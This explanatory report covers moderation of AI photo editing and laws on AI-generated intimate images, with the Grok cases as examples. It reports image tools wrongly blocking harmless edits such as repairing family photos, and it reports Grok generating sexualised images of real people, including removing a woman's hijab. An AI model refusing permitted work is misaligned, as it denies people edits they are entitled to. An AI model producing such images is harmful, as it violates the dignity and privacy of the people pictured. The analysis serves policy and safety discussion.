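The easiest improvement is to tell people why an edit was blocked. In *Zero-Tolerance Policy on Photos Causes Silent Failure and Customer Churn*, a paying Gemini user reported that the software blocked changes such as colour correction on a personal photo, without an error message or reason. With a short notice such as "this photo appears to show a child", a 22-year-old could see that the software had misjudged their age. The user with the bench photo would also have known whether to complain about the software or the rule.

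A detailed explanation of a refusal could help someone with bad intentions adjust their request, but a broad category reveals much less than the exact word or score. OpenAI already gives developers such a category in some error messages. In *Review on updates (they are sucking)*, a reply signed Mark G acknowledged that OpenAI's filter sometimes "overcorrects" and suggested rewording requests or reporting the problem. If rewording is the usual remedy, refusing without explanation makes honest users practise the same trial and error as people trying to get round the rules. A study reported by UChicago CS, the University of Chicago's computer science department, also favours more transparent moderation.

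Explaining a refusal can show users that it was a mistake, but an appeal can correct it. Human review of appeals would be expensive, though. If users appealed 1% of the 30 million hypothetical wrongful refusals, reviewers would receive 300,000 appeals a week. At two minutes each, these would take 10,000 hours, or 250 people working 40 hours a week. Reviewers would also see strangers' family photos and medical pictures, so the service should ask users before sending their photos to a person.

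A second automatic check would be faster, but repeating the same check is a poor appeal because it gives harmful requests more chances to pass. If a harmful request has a 5% chance of passing each time, and the attempts are independent, it has a 23% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. A better appeal would use a more capable model or new information, such as the user's answer to a question about the photo.

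Companies could also stop charging for edits they block by mistake. The developer who started the thread *Image Generation* on OpenAI's forum objected to being charged for a harmless photo edit that moderation rejected. A refund wouldn't give the user the edit, but it would give the company a financial reason to measure how often it blocks harmless requests.

### Safer partial edits

The software can do the safe part of a request instead of refusing all of it. For photos of children, a company could allow cropping, colour correction, scratch repair and new backgrounds while blocking changes to the body or clothing. The 90-year-old would get her portrait repaired, and a parent could replace the parking lot behind their child, even if the age classifier correctly detected a child. This seems the best remedy for family photos because it doesn't require a much more accurate classifier.

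*SafeEditor* (2025) applies a related idea after generation. To reduce over-refusal, it edits an unsafe image into a safe one instead of discarding it. The thinking mode OpenAI added with Images 2.0 does something similar before generating the image.

This approach can fail people who need the sensitive part of the photo. A patient who wants to brighten a photo of her mastectomy scar cannot use a version that covers the scar with a blouse. If the service changes the request, it should say so and offer to leave the photo untouched, because a failed edit that the user isn't told about is harder to count and to appeal than a visible refusal.

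### Looser rules for verified users

A company could also give more freedom to users it has checked. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes estimating whether a ChatGPT account belongs to someone under 18, partly so the company can "treat adults like adults". This could reduce refusals that exist only to keep minors from seeing adult material.

Verifying that the user is an adult doesn't protect the person in the photo, though. A verified 40-year-old man can upload a picture of a colleague as easily as one of himself. For edits that involve bare skin, matching the user's face to the photo would be more relevant. This could help the patient if her face is in the picture, but not if she uploads a close-up of her scar.

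One participant in *Restrictions in AI Content Generation* worried that giving some users more freedom than others could become a kind of social credit system. The worry is reasonable if the company bases that freedom on an opaque score of past behaviour. It is weaker if the company checks one relevant fact, explains why, and lets people who don't provide documents or a face scan keep making ordinary edits. Repairing a photo of a grandmother, for example, should not require proof of identity.

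## What the law requires

A law on edited photos can bind the person who makes or shares a picture, the platform that shows it, or the company that supplies the editing tool. Before 2026, most of the rules applied to people and platforms. If a stranger made a fake nude from someone's photo and posted it, prosecutors in many places could charge the stranger, and the website might have to delete the picture. Hardly any law required the company that supplied the tool to block the edit. The European Union began applying such a requirement on 2 December 2026, at least for nudity.

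### People who make or share a picture

The main US federal law is the Take It Down Act, signed on 19 May 2025. Its criminal part took effect immediately, while platforms had a year to prepare, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025). The Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without their consent. The ban covers a "digital forgery", meaning an image that was made or altered with software and that a reasonable person could not tell from a real one. For a forgery of an adult, prosecutors must also show that the publisher meant to cause harm or did cause it. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the image shows a minor.

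A man who uses AI to undress a colleague in a photo and keeps the result on his phone does not break this law, because he has not published anything. A sexual image of a child, however, can be a crime under other laws even if nobody else sees it. The Act also defines "intimate" narrowly. The definition includes exposed genitals, exposed female nipples and sexually explicit conduct, but not a person in a bikini. Much of what @Grok posted at the turn of the year was therefore probably not a federal crime under the Act.

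In England and Wales, sharing a fake intimate image without consent has been an offence since January 2024. Since February 2026, it has also been an offence to create or request one of an adult without consent, even if nobody shares it. The offence of requesting helps in AI editing cases, because a user might otherwise argue that the software created the image.

A 2024 EU directive requires member states to criminalise making and then publicly sharing sexually explicit fakes that are likely to cause serious harm. Member states have until June 2027 to comply and can pass stricter laws.

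The table shows how three of these laws apply to editing an adult colleague's photo. The right-hand column covers the EU's new ban on AI systems, which mainly concerns the companies that supply them.

| Edit | US Take It Down Act | Creation offence in England and Wales | EU ban on AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic nude, kept private | Not covered | Crime | Covered |
| Realistic nude, posted publicly | Usually a crime | Crime | Covered |
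| Underwear | Not covered | Probably a crime | Not covered |
| Bikini | Not covered | Unclear | Not covered |
| Hijab removed, nothing else changed | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

Masnick (2026) wrote in July that police had arrested several people for using Grok to make child abuse images, in some cases after X reported them to NCMEC. xAI has also sued a user over such images, in line with Musk's position that users should face the consequences.

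The Take It Down Act doesn't give the person pictured a right to sue whoever made the image. A separate bill, the DEFIANCE Act, would create that right. The Senate passed it in January 2026, but it needed the House's approval to become law.

### Platforms that show it

Since 19 May 2026, the Take It Down Act has required platforms to let people request the removal of intimate images. A platform must remove the image and any known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can seek penalties of $53,088 per violation (FTC, 2026).

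A request must identify the image, give contact details and include a statement that the person believes in good faith that it is non-consensual, according to the National Law Review. A woman who doesn't know that a picture exists can't request its removal. Two days is also a long time on a busy platform. At the rate Conger and colleagues measured for early January, @Grok would have posted nearly a million images of all kinds in that time:

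4.4 million ÷ 9 days × 2 days ≈ 980,000

The FTC started with sites built to undress people in photos, sending warning letters to 12 of them on 20 May, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites to comply* (2026). In its published template for the letters, the FTC (2026) cites one specific failing, the lack of a process for requesting the removal of images on the site. It does not allege that making those images broke the Act. In June the Justice Department seized websites that had published forged nudes of women, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026).

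Britain's Online Safety Act requires platforms to take proportionate measures to prevent people from encountering illegal intimate images, and to remove such images swiftly once they know about them. The regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X on 12 January 2026. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the most serious cases can ask a court to block a site.

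Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) reports that the case was still open on 14 October and that Ofcom had not issued provisional findings. Ofcom had found that accounts without age checks could still see pornography on X under certain conditions, a problem unrelated to the reports about Grok. X fixed the problem, and Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content. Nine months without provisional findings is slow given that the edits in question took seconds to make, though narrowing the case may speed it up.

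Ofcom's powers also depend on where an image appears. The Act treats an AI-made picture posted on X like any other post, but a chatbot that doesn't let users interact with each other can fall outside it, according to the law firm Katten. In February, Ofcom decided that xAI was outside its jurisdiction for this investigation, Digital Policy Alert reports. Ofcom could examine how X handled a bikini picture in a public thread, but not how xAI handled the same picture made in the separate Grok app.

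The European Commission opened a case against X in January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. It is examining whether X assessed and reduced the risks of Grok's features before adding them, including the spread of manipulated sexual images. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide turnover. Unlike a duty to remove content, this law can apply to a decision X made before anyone requested an edit.

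### Companies that supply the editor

The Take It Down Act does not require an AI editor to check an upload, estimate anyone's age, ask about consent, refuse an instruction or test its model. An editor that returns a picture only to the user may not count as a "covered platform". The FTC's template letter defines covered platforms as services that mainly provide a forum for users' content, or that publish or host non-consensual intimate images as a regular part of their business. The letters also say the agency can act against unfair or deceptive practices under its general powers. Those powers may be the better federal route against an editor, though they are much less specific than a written duty to prevent such edits.

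Section 230, a 1996 US law, can often protect websites from liability for what their users post, because it prevents a service from being treated as the publisher of content that somebody else provided. It is disputed whether the law also protects a company whose own model generates the image. When someone uses an AI tool to undress a person in a photo, the user provides the photo and the instruction, but the company's software generates the naked body, which is a strong reason to treat the company as at least a co-author.

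Some states regulate the tools directly. Minnesota passed a law in 2026 that bans "nudification" technology, and xAI has sued to block it. Since July 2024, Tennessee's ELVIS Act has applied to software whose primary purpose is to produce someone's likeness or voice without permission, which probably excludes general photo editors. Since January 2026, California's law on sexual deepfakes has also made businesses liable if they knowingly help undressing services operate.

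The NO FAKES Act, a federal bill reintroduced in April 2025, would give everyone, including private individuals, a right over realistic digital replicas of their voice and likeness. It would also create liability for products designed primarily to make unauthorised replicas, with exceptions for news, parody and satire. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

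The British government announced in December 2025 that it would ban tools designed to create fake nudes. In February 2026 it said it would also bring all AI chatbots under the Online Safety Act's rules on illegal content. Both were proposals at that point. A ban on tools "designed" for undressing would cover an app with no other function, but not Grok, which people also use for tasks such as writing emails. The chatbot plan would therefore matter more for general-purpose image editors.

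### The EU's ban on undressing systems

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, to ban AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activity, without that person's explicit consent. A parallel rule covers child sexual abuse material but allows for national legal defences, which can include safety testing.

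A supplier can break the ban in two ways. It can offer a system intended for such images, or it can offer a general system that fails both parts of this test:

- The images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", and users can get them without significant technical modification.
- The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent them reliably and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

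A single bad picture would therefore not prove a violation. But Grok would very likely have been in violation if it had produced nudes as readily as it produced bikini pictures in early January, since Reuters and AI Forensics found that plain requests were enough to get the bikini pictures.

The regulation's preamble lists examples of safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, checking prompts and outputs, detecting abuse and acting on complaints. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood. The law doesn't set a maximum failure rate, so nobody yet knows whether a rate like the 1.09% in OpenAI's adversarial tests would be low enough. A company that has measured its failures will be much better able to show that its safeguards are adequate than one that can only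 list its filters.

For open-weight models, the original developer's liability depends heavily on what counts as "significant technical modification". Retraining a model on nude images probably qualifies, so the original developer would not be liable for the result, but leaving out a separate nudity filter probably doesn't. A developer whose only safeguard is a filter that users can skip therefore has more reason to worry about liability than one that has also trained limits into the model.

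The position of hosts such as Hugging Face is less clear. The ban applies to placing a system on the market, putting it into service and using it. Someone who builds an undressing Space and offers it to the public seems to fit that wording better than the site that hosts it. The host still has duties under the Digital Services Act, including acting on notices about illegal content. France referred the AI Forensics findings to the Commission in July, before the ban applied.

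The ban on using such systems is also limited to "deployers", a term that in the AI Act excludes people using AI for personal, non-professional purposes. If a man at home uses AI to make a colleague appear nude in a photo, his conduct is therefore mostly a matter for criminal law.

The ban doesn't cover edits that leave the exposure of intimate parts and the nature of any sexual activity unchanged. It therefore doesn't apply to a patient brightening her surgery photo, but it also doesn't apply to someone sharpening a stolen nude. The preamble also excludes partly nude pictures that don't reveal intimate parts, so the ban would not have stopped the bikini edits on X.

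Jarovsky (2026) explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of up to €700 million, while a start-up with a turnover of €2 million that offers an undressing tool could face at most €140,000. Losing the right to offer its product in the EU would be the greater threat to the start-up.

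Another EU rule requires AI systems to mark the images they produce in a machine-readable way, which helps people identify fakes but doesn't prevent them. The rule took effect for new systems on 2 August and for older ones on 2 December. Jarovsky notes an exception for standard editing that doesn't substantially alter the input, which might cover a small colour correction.

### Data protection law and faces

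Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a photo of an identifiable person is personal data, so a company needs a legal basis to process it. The photo counts as biometric data, a more protected category, only when software processes the face to identify someone, which usually requires that person's explicit consent.

Consent rules for face scans affect which of the safeguards discussed earlier a company can use. A company can ask an account holder for consent to compare their selfie with their own beach photo, but it can't easily get consent from every stranger whose face it would scan to look for politicians or people who have refused edits. Estimating whether someone is under 18 is simpler, because the software doesn't need to identify them. In the US, Illinois has required written consent for scans of face geometry since 2008, and people can sue companies that don't get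 it.

The GDPR exempts individuals' purely personal activities, but not companies that supply the software. Ireland's data protection regulator, which supervises X for the EU, opened an inquiry in February into sexualised images made with Grok. The UK Information Commissioner's Office also began an investigation, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* In these cases, regulators can examine whether it was lawful to process people's photos at all, even where editing someone into a bikini is not a crime.

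### Lawsuits and investigations over Grok

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into xAI on 14 January 2026. Two days later he sent the company a letter demanding that it immediately stop creating and distributing non-consensual intimate images and child abuse material.

Virginia and Oregon sued in November. Outlook India's *'Weak Safeguards Were A Feature'* (2026) reports that both states blame inadequate safeguards for letting users generate the images. They also allege that Grok had a "spicy mode" built to produce nudity, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026). If the states can prove that, the company will have a harder time blaming users who got around its protections.

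Mullick (2026) reports in *Woman sues xAI over Grok-generated abuse images* that a Wyoming woman joined a lawsuit alleging that someone used Grok to generate thousands of abusive images from her childhood photo. An AI image editor that checks ages would have to recognise that such a photo shows a child, even though the person may be an adult by the time the case begins.

Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, the founder of MuslimGirl.com, sued xAI and X in a federal court in California on 18 November. She had posted a photo of herself in a fur coat and hijab, and users then asked Grok to sexualise it. She alleges that Grok posted pictures of her in bikinis and lingerie, one with her hijab and original outfit removed, and others with slurs written on her forehead. The allegations are unproven. Bot Mutiny's *Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026) summarises the complaint, and the Brazilian newspaper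 Estadão also covered the case in *Muçulmana processa X por montagens do Grok que removem hijab*.

According to the complaint, after she reported the images in early January, X hid them from her but left them visible to everyone else. The Take It Down Act's removal duty would not have helped, because it began four months later and doesn't cover images that merely show someone in a bikini or without a hijab. The complaint argues that removing the hijab "specifically targeted her religious presentation and identity". A court that accepted this as a legal harm would go beyond the nudity test in most of the new statutes.

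### Safeguards regulators have demanded

In January, 35 US attorneys general wrote to xAI asking how it would stop Grok from producing such images, remove existing ones and act against the users responsible. They also wanted X users to be able to stop Grok from editing their photos. X later added a setting for uploaders that partly meets this request.

Canada's privacy commissioner recommended that xAI suspend its image tool, but the company agreed only to lesser measures, such as independent audits. The audits could be especially useful to outsiders if the results are published.

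Ofcom (2026) warned platforms in September that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes. In 2025 it had proposed hash matching, which works against reposts of a known image but not against a new edit.

### Objections from free-expression and privacy advocates

Miers (2025), in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, accepts that non-consensual intimate imagery is a serious harm but calls the Act "a weapon of mass censorship". Miers objects mainly to the incentives it gives platforms. A platform risks a large penalty if it leaves up an image it should have removed, but the Act protects it from liability if it removes a lawful one in good faith. The person who posted the image has no guaranteed way to contest the removal, and the Act has no specific penalty for false requests. A politician could try to use the process to remove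 an embarrassing but genuine picture.

Supporters can reply that the definition of an intimate image is narrow and that a wrongly removed picture usually does less damage than a fake nude left online. Those are good reasons for quick removal but not for leaving out an appeal, because a platform could take the picture down within 48 hours and still let the poster challenge the decision afterwards.

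Minnesota's ban faces a similar objection. Masnick (2026) thinks people should shun undressing apps, but calls the law "ridiculously overbroad" and expects it to fail under the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The state's lawmakers have defended it. The EU addressed this kind of criticism in the text of its own ban, which it describes as "closely tailored". The ban covers only realistic pictures of identifiable people, allows edits made with consent, and excludes cartoons and virtual clothing try-ons. It requires only reasonable safeguards from general-purpose editors. Those limits should reduce wrongful refusals, although a company that fears a 7% fine may still block more than the law requires.

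The Take It Down Act exempts email but has no clear exemption for encrypted messaging, where the provider can't see what people send. Privacy advocates worry most about private messages, because companies might weaken encryption or scan messages to comply. The Act doesn't require either, and a private chat may not count as a "forum" under the Act, but an explicit exemption would have settled whether private chats are covered.

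Proving consent also creates a privacy risk. Under the EU regulation, systems intended for intimate images should collect and demonstrate the consent of the person shown, in line with data protection law. A service that does this properly will hold a record linking real people to nude pictures of themselves, and a leak of that record would be very damaging. An ordinary editor that refuses to add nudity to photos of real people does not need such a record.
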